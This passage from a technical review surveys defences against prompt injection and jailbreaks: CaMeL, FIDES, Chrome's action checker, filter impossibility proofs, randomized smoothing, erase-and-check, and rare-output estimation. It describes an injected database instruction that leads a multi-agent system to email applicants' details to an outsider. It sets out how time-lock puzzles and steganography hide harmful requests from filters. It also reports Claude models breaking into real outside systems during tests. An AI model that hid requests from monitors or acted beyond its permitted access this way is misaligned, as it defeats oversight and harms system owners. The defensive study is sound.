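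Zero successes in 629 attempts would put the true rate below about 0.5% if the attempts were independent and future attacks resembled these, but neither condition is likely to hold. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a simple filter, a language model that deletes suspicious instructions from tool outputs. It too reduced successful attacks to 0%, and the agent still completed 74.1% of its tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. A score of zero on AgentDojo is therefore not enough to distinguish a system with a guarantee from one with a good filter, and CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it than its score. In the adaptive tests in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

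The banking results show how much each part of the design contributes. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In the first group, of 97, the attack needs an action that the user's task would not normally involve, such as a payment during a request to summarise recent transactions. Fixing the program in advance is generally enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47, the program already contains the action the attacker wants, so stopping the attack depends on the policies.

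With the policies off, fixing the program in advance failed twice in the first group, once with each of the two models tested. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly, and the planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained. Turning the policies on blocked every attack but cut the tasks completed with GPT-5.2 from 32 of 48 to 18.

Garby and colleagues also discuss two injections that succeeded in the designers' own evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a document, and the attacker had changed the document. A record of where data came from cannot show whether the user would have wanted that payment. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which the benchmark counted as a success for the attacker.

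AgentDojo may also make defended agents look more useful than they would be in practice. Under attack, Meta SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but 53.4% on *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

### FIDES: hiding only what is dangerous

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data, which is difficult when the right action depends on what an email contains. Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner choose one action at a time. The planner can read trusted data that a tool returns, but FIDES stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

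Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner needs only a yes or no answer, so FIDES can have an isolated model read the emails and restrict its output to those two options. An attacker who controls the answer controls one bit of what the planner receives. With k possible answers, the attacker controls at most log₂ k bits, or three bits for eight answers. A policy can let a short answer like this influence an action while blocking free text from the same emails.

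Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Their attack counts exclude cases they judged the benchmark to have scored wrongly. They ran FIDES without the forced short answers because few of the tasks needed them.

| Agent | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
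| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack even on the ordinary agent, but once that agent had read any untrusted text, they prevented it from doing much else. FIDES left the agent more useful in three of the four settings. Many of its failures came from the model mishandling variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Better models can therefore complete more tasks under the same guarantee.

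That guarantee covers only direct flows of information, so an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something from its choices. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean forbidding nearly every visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

### Other designs and what Chrome uses

Developers can get stronger protection by restricting what an agent can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs and apply them to ten kinds of agent. In the most restrictive design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending customers a link to their last order, and never sees the results. In another, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can do little more than be misclassified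 as an invoice. CaMeL is their example of a more flexible design, in which the agent writes a program. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as those agents depend on current kinds of language model.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to contain. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program covering the situations the agent might meet, such as an unexpected pop-up. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. False information on the screen could still make them take a branch that suited the attacker, and policies helped little because what a click does depends on what is under the pointer.

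Guarantees can also fail when several protected agents work together. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent, then passed the task to a notification agent with a line like this:

```
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary)
```

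This repeats the mistake in the first SQL query. Each agent followed its own program correctly, but the summary contained an instruction planted in the database, and the notification agent treated the whole line as a request from its user. It sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, much as a parameterised query does. Across five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new protocol. The new protocol adds little on this benchmark, but it closes a gap that an attacker could look for.

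Google has built part of this idea into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate Gemini model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The checker receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot pass instructions to it directly. Parker says CaMeL partly inspired this design. Google also lists the checker among the protections for Chrome's auto browse feature.

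Chrome does not have CaMeL's guarantee, however, because the model that plans the actions still reads web pages and the checker relies on a model's judgement. Chrome does limit the agent to sites relevant to the task, though the first version did not yet keep separate lists of sites the agent could read and sites it could act on. Fixed rules require the user's confirmation before the agent visits banking or medical sites. Parker does not report an attack success rate for the whole system.

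### The limits of containment

Someone has to write the policies, and they are hard to get right. A rule that lets an agent pay only people the user has named will block payment of an attacker's invoice, but also of a genuine one from a new plumber. The developer can let the user decide in such cases, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If one request in a thousand is malicious, a user who always clicks "approve" is right 99.9% of the time and has little reason to stop.

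Containment also works only if people set it up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environments and left them connected. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and also that its models should behave well when isolation fails.

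CaMeL offers little protection when the user is the attacker. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the request u, so the program π already does what the attacker wants, and guaranteeing that the agent follows π doesn't help. Policies can still forbid some actions regardless of who requests them, just as a sandbox restricts ordinary software. But if the harm lies in the text of an answer, such as instructions for making a weapon, there is no later action for a policy to block. The developer has to screen the text itself, as the classifiers around Fable 5 do, or control who can use the model.

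Companies can vet users, monitor accounts and ban people who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, influence campaigns and biological misuse. The company used what it learned from each operation to strengthen its safeguards. Monitoring can stop a long project partway through, but it cannot take back an answer someone has already read, and it does not cover people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

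## What has been proved about filters and guarantees

CaMeL's guarantee does not cover the text of an answer. Researchers have proved that some defences that screen text or images will hold against every attack of a certain kind, and that others cannot. These proofs use very different amounts of knowledge about the model.

### A message the filter has no time to read

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case that a defence has to use the model's internals. They study prompt filters, programs that read each prompt and either reject it or pass it to the model. The filter's designers can send the model unlimited test prompts, but the filter cannot use the model's weights. It has to run significantly faster than the model and accept nearly all harmless prompts.

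Ball and colleagues prove a theorem about any source of varied, harmless prompts, which stands in for ordinary users. For any such source, there is a model, and a way of writing prompts that make it give harmful answers, such that no filter of this kind can tell those prompts from the harmless ones. Cryptographers call two such kinds of text computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no program within a given time limit can separate them noticeably better than by guessing.

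The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to solve, however many processors the solver has. In a version that Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, picks a number r and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

To find it, the solver squares r repeatedly, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help, and nobody knows a shortcut that works without p and q. The maker, who knows them, can compute e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then r^e mod n, which takes far fewer steps.

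With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4 and computes 2⁴ = 16. With primes as large as those used in practice and a t of one billion, the solver needs a billion squarings and the maker needs a few thousand.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's answer as the key. After some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker then hides these bits in a natural prompt by using them in place of the random choices a language model makes as it writes. For example, if the source of harmless prompts begins with "Could" half the time and "Please" the other half, the attacker uses the first bit to choose between them and later bits to choose later words. Because the bits look random, the prompt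 looks just like any other from that source. Anyone with a copy of the source can recover the bits from the words.

The model in the proof recovers the bits, solves the puzzle in t steps, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs for far fewer than t steps cannot even detect that the prompt contains a puzzle.

Two further theorems assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a public one. The filter then fails even if it runs longer than the model, as long as its running time grows polynomially, and the proofs need weaker cryptographic assumptions. Ball and colleagues also consider filters that reword prompts instead of rejecting them. These fail too if the attacker hides the message in a watermark (a statistical pattern in text) that survives the kinds of rewording the filter can do.

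### Does the theorem call for an explanation?

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that black-box access to the model is not enough. Their conclusion concerns access and computing power, and the main theorem gives no special role to understanding how the model works. An engineer who knew every detail of the model in the proof, including how it decodes prompts, still could not build a fast filter, because the puzzle has no known shortcut for anyone except its maker. A filter with as much computing time as the model could run a copy of the model and check the answer, and nobody would need to understand how the copy works.

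They anticipate this reply, and ask who would make sure that a filter as powerful as the model is safe, and why it shouldn't simply replace the model. They raise the same objection to Bengio and colleagues' proposal for a guardrail AI that explains the world but has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail would need to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. The objection is fair, but it concerns cost and trust, not whether such a filter is possible. A filter only has to return a verdict, which is easier to train and test than answering every question people ask.

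A monitor inside the model might avoid the theorem's limit with less computation. Once the model has decrypted the request, its activations have to represent the request in some form, so a probe could use the result of the long computation without repeating it. Anthropic's probe may benefit in a similar but smaller way from what Claude has already worked out about a disguised request. A probe isn't guaranteed to succeed, because whoever built the model could also scramble its activations. But the theorem doesn't rule out using an internal signal, and a defender can use one without explaining it.

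An explanation would help before the model is released. A developer who discovered that the model decodes hidden messages could decide not to release it, and would then not need a filter to catch those messages.

The theorem's relevance to real attackers is doubtful. It proves that some models are impossible to filter, not that Claude or GPT is one of them, and Ball and colleagues admit that their model behaves in a contrived way. An attacker has to work with the model a company has released. A language model also does only a fixed number of steps in sequence for each token, so solving a long puzzle would take many tokens of reasoning or an outside tool, and the company could monitor both. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. A flaw in Ethereum contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money, seemed purely theoretical until a thief used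 it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

### Judging the answer instead

A filter that reads the model's answer has more information, and it could easily detect harm if harm were always visible in the text. Ball and colleagues therefore define harm by what an answer leads to in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can check in advance. They prove that for every model there is another of similar speed, and a definition of harm, for which no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model. The proof hides a message in the answer as before, but with a puzzle that takes so long to solve that only "the world" can solve it.

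Their practical example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. The result matters less for jailbreaks, because the attacker has to be able to use the answer. A good filter can usually recognise instructions for making a poison if a novice can follow them.

The exception is an attacker who has a key that the filter lacks. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) based an earlier impossibility result on this idea in *LLM Censorship*. Suppose a user can describe any reversible transformation, such as a cipher, and the model can apply it to its answer. If an answer is forbidden, its transformed version should be forbidden too, because the user can turn it back. But for any permitted answer of limited length, such as a bread recipe, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into that answer. A filter that doesn't know which transformations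 the user knows can't rule out that the recipe is a forbidden text in disguise, so it has to permit everything or nothing.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion is less alarming than it looks. A transformation that turns instructions for a weapon into a bread recipe would have to contain much of the instructions itself, so a user who could reverse it would learn little from the model. Attackers therefore need a general-purpose cipher. The output of an ordinary one looks like gibberish, which a filter can block, though this would inconvenience people who work with encoded data. A filter that also reads the prompt can see the user's description of the transformation. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the only general way to find out what such a description does is to run it, so computing time again limits what the filter can check.

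They also apply Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect checker for memory errors, to filters that judge what a model-written program will do. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but malware detection shows how hard the problem is in practice.

Another of their arguments would hold even if we fully understood the model. A knowledgeable attacker can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Each answer is acceptable and nothing goes wrong inside the model, so neither a filter nor a circuit diagram would reveal a problem. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do over time. Shumailov later helped design CaMeL, which takes a similar approach to agents.

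### A guarantee that treats the model as a black box

If a guarantee always required an explanation, nobody could give one for a network they did not understand. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave one for image classifiers of any kind. Their method adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label:

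g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel value gets its own random change, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If f gives the top label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B, then no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

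Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The distance R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker limited to a change of that size could alter one value by 163 out of 255, or a thousand values by about 5 each.

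The guarantee works because the noise is large compared with the attack. The noisy copies of a slightly shifted image mostly overlap with those of the original, so the share of copies that f assigns to each label cannot differ much between the two groups, however f works internally. Even for the worst possible f, the probability of the top label after a shift of length d is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 can lower this probability from 90% to no less than 75%, and only a shift of at least 0.64 can lower it to 50%.

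Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, photographs sorted into a thousand classes. The table shows the share of photographs the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee at each distance, and its accuracy without an attack.

| Guaranteed distance | Correct with guarantee | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
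| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Calculating the guarantee for each picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, with a 0.1% chance that the guarantee was wrong. An ordinary prediction needed only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. At the time, methods that checked a network exactly by analysing its weights could not handle more than about 100,000 activations, so only the black-box method worked on large networks.

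A second theorem shows that for any change larger than R, there is some classifier with the same two probabilities that the change would fool. Guaranteeing a larger distance therefore requires knowing something more about the classifier. More knowledge of the network could strengthen the guarantee, even though the basic guarantee needs none.

### Erasing what the attacker added

Text has no natural measure of a small change, so smoothing does not carry over directly. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, chose a class of attack they could define exactly, in which someone adds up to d tokens to a harmful request. Their defence, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on each version made by removing between one and d tokens from the end. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

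If an attacker adds no more than d tokens to the end of a request P, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is P itself, so it rejects the attack whenever the filter flags P alone. This proves that erase-and-check catches at least as large a share of harmful requests under such attacks as the filter catches without them. Kumar and colleagues could therefore establish this minimum without running any attacks. It was 92% for a filter made by prompting Llama 2, and 100% on 120 test requests for DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task.

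The number of versions the filter has to check depends heavily on where the attacker may add tokens. The table shows this number for a 40-token prompt with d = 20.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Anywhere, one by one | about 619 billion |

In the last case, the DistilBERT filter took 28 seconds per prompt with d set to only 6. Checking more versions of a prompt also makes the filter more likely to flag a harmless one. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its errors were independent, checking 21 versions would raise the rate to 19%. Real errors overlap a great deal, and with d at 20 the Llama 2 filter wrongly flagged only about 3% of harmless prompts when it erased from the end. Its accuracy dropped faster when it allowed for a block anywhere in the prompt.

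Erase-and-check needs no knowledge of the protected model's internals, and it works against added text that nobody has invented yet. In that respect it resembles a stack canary. But it does not protect against requests that are reworded, translated or wrapped in a long story, the disguises that give developers the most trouble. It also inherits the filter's mistakes, so the guarantee does not cover the 8% of plain harmful requests that Llama 2 missed.

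Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions. This caught over 90% of attacks by an adapted form of GCG in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt, but the guarantee no longer applied.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

The seL4 team proved a program correct by reasoning about its code, and a similar proof for a neural network would have to reason about its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether explaining how a network works makes such a proof easier. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

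The researchers then worked out how the models do it. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so a number larger by three gets about 41 times as much. The head then copies whatever it attends to, which is nearly always the largest number.

One can prove how accurate such a model is by running it on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million), but this is infeasible for larger models. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that use the explanation of how the model works to avoid checking every input. One relies on the model being a sum of a few separate parts, so if it is correct on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the inputs that mix them. Because attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, shorter proofs group all sufficiently small numbers together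 and assume the worst case for the group.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Split the model into parts | about 34 million | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use how attention works | about 2 million | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with cruder addition of errors | about 2 million | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

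The last column shows how many numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour after accepting everything the proof assumes about it. This count falls as the proofs get shorter, which is the main evidence that shorter proofs need more understanding. The proofs in the bottom two rows differ only in how they add two quantities. One assumes the worst about each quantity separately, while the other uses the knowledge that one quantity barely varies with a particular input. Using that knowledge doubles the accuracy proved for about the same amount of arithmetic. Some of the other short proofs, which used no knowledge of this kind, established an accuracy of almost zero.

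Proofs also tended to be stronger for models that the explanation fitted better, even when the proofs were equally long. *Compact Proofs* therefore offers a way to grade an explanation, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends for explanations from any source. Such a grade is hard to fake, because the plausible explanations that researchers can give for random networks would not shorten a proof.

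Errors with no known pattern stop the method from scaling. Every explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise. A hundred independent errors of size 1 usually add up to about 10, because many cancel out. If researchers can't prove the errors are independent, they have to allow for a total of 100, and the gap grows as errors pass from one part of the model to the next. Even in these tiny models, one approximation had a small actual error, but the provable limit on that error was so much larger that the proof was useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why the errors cancel.

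A proof about jailbreaks would face two more obstacles. First, nobody has an exact definition of a harmless reply, as there is for the largest of four numbers. Second, these proofs guarantee only average accuracy, and an attacker needs just one input on which the model fails. A guarantee of 95.31% leaves about 787,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

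Gross and colleagues suggest settling for reasoned estimates where proofs are infeasible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, mainly studies such estimates. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how likely a small language model is to choose a particular token when its input consists of random tokens of a given type. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few to expect the model to choose the token even once.

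One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the search. If the search makes the token a thousand times more likely, each success counts as a thousandth of one. The other group doesn't search for such inputs. The better method in this group splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and recombines them in every possible way, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both groups did better than plain sampling, and the search methods did best.

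Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second group because search cannot always find the inputs that lead to a given output. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled fingerprint 256 bits long. Nobody can find an input with a given fingerprint, but anyone who knows how the model works can estimate the probability of that fingerprint at one in 2²⁵⁶. Search also fails on the secret-key model of Ball and colleagues, where the failure is dangerous. Only someone with the key can write the prompts that work, so red-teamers would find none while the attacker succeeded every time.

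Developers could also use an estimate as a defence by training the model to lower it. If the estimate comes from a search, this amounts to adversarial training on the examples found. Training against an estimate derived from the model's activations would be new, and it might remove failures that no search had found.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. If exactly one of them is a jailbreak, a random prompt has a 1 in 10⁹⁴ chance of being it, and an estimate has to be accurate at that level to rule out the jailbreak. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) still works with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities, so nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion.

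The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved to simpler networks to build a theory first, as the talk *Low probability estimation* explains. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of what the theory should achieve. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who knows this can measure each condition with a few million samples and multiply the results to get one in 10¹⁸, while someone who doesn't would need about 10¹⁸ samples. In 2025 ARC conjectured that for any kind of network, reasoning from structure can do at least as well as random sampling with the same computing time, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network. ARC has a method that beats sampling on simple networks with random weights, and partial results for a two-layer network with one trained layer.

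The explanations ARC wants are for an algorithm to use in computing the estimate, rather than for people to read. They could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Such an explanation would be mechanistic in the sense that it would predict new cases from the model's parts, but it would not help any engineer understand the model better. It would also avoid Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection to explanations short enough for a person to hold in mind.

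Cryptography presents another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that a program could be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. If a model's weights hid an algorithm in this way, studying them after training would be useless. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC proposes to watch the training instead and record each piece of structure as it forms. ARC acknowledges in the same overview that it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate.

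In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's new executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers. GPT-5.6 solves simple, randomly generated mathematics problems at a high rate, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works, so they have to measure it by running the model. The post is mainly about AI systems that escape human control, but a guarantee against jailbreaks would also need the ability to predict a model's behaviour from how it works.
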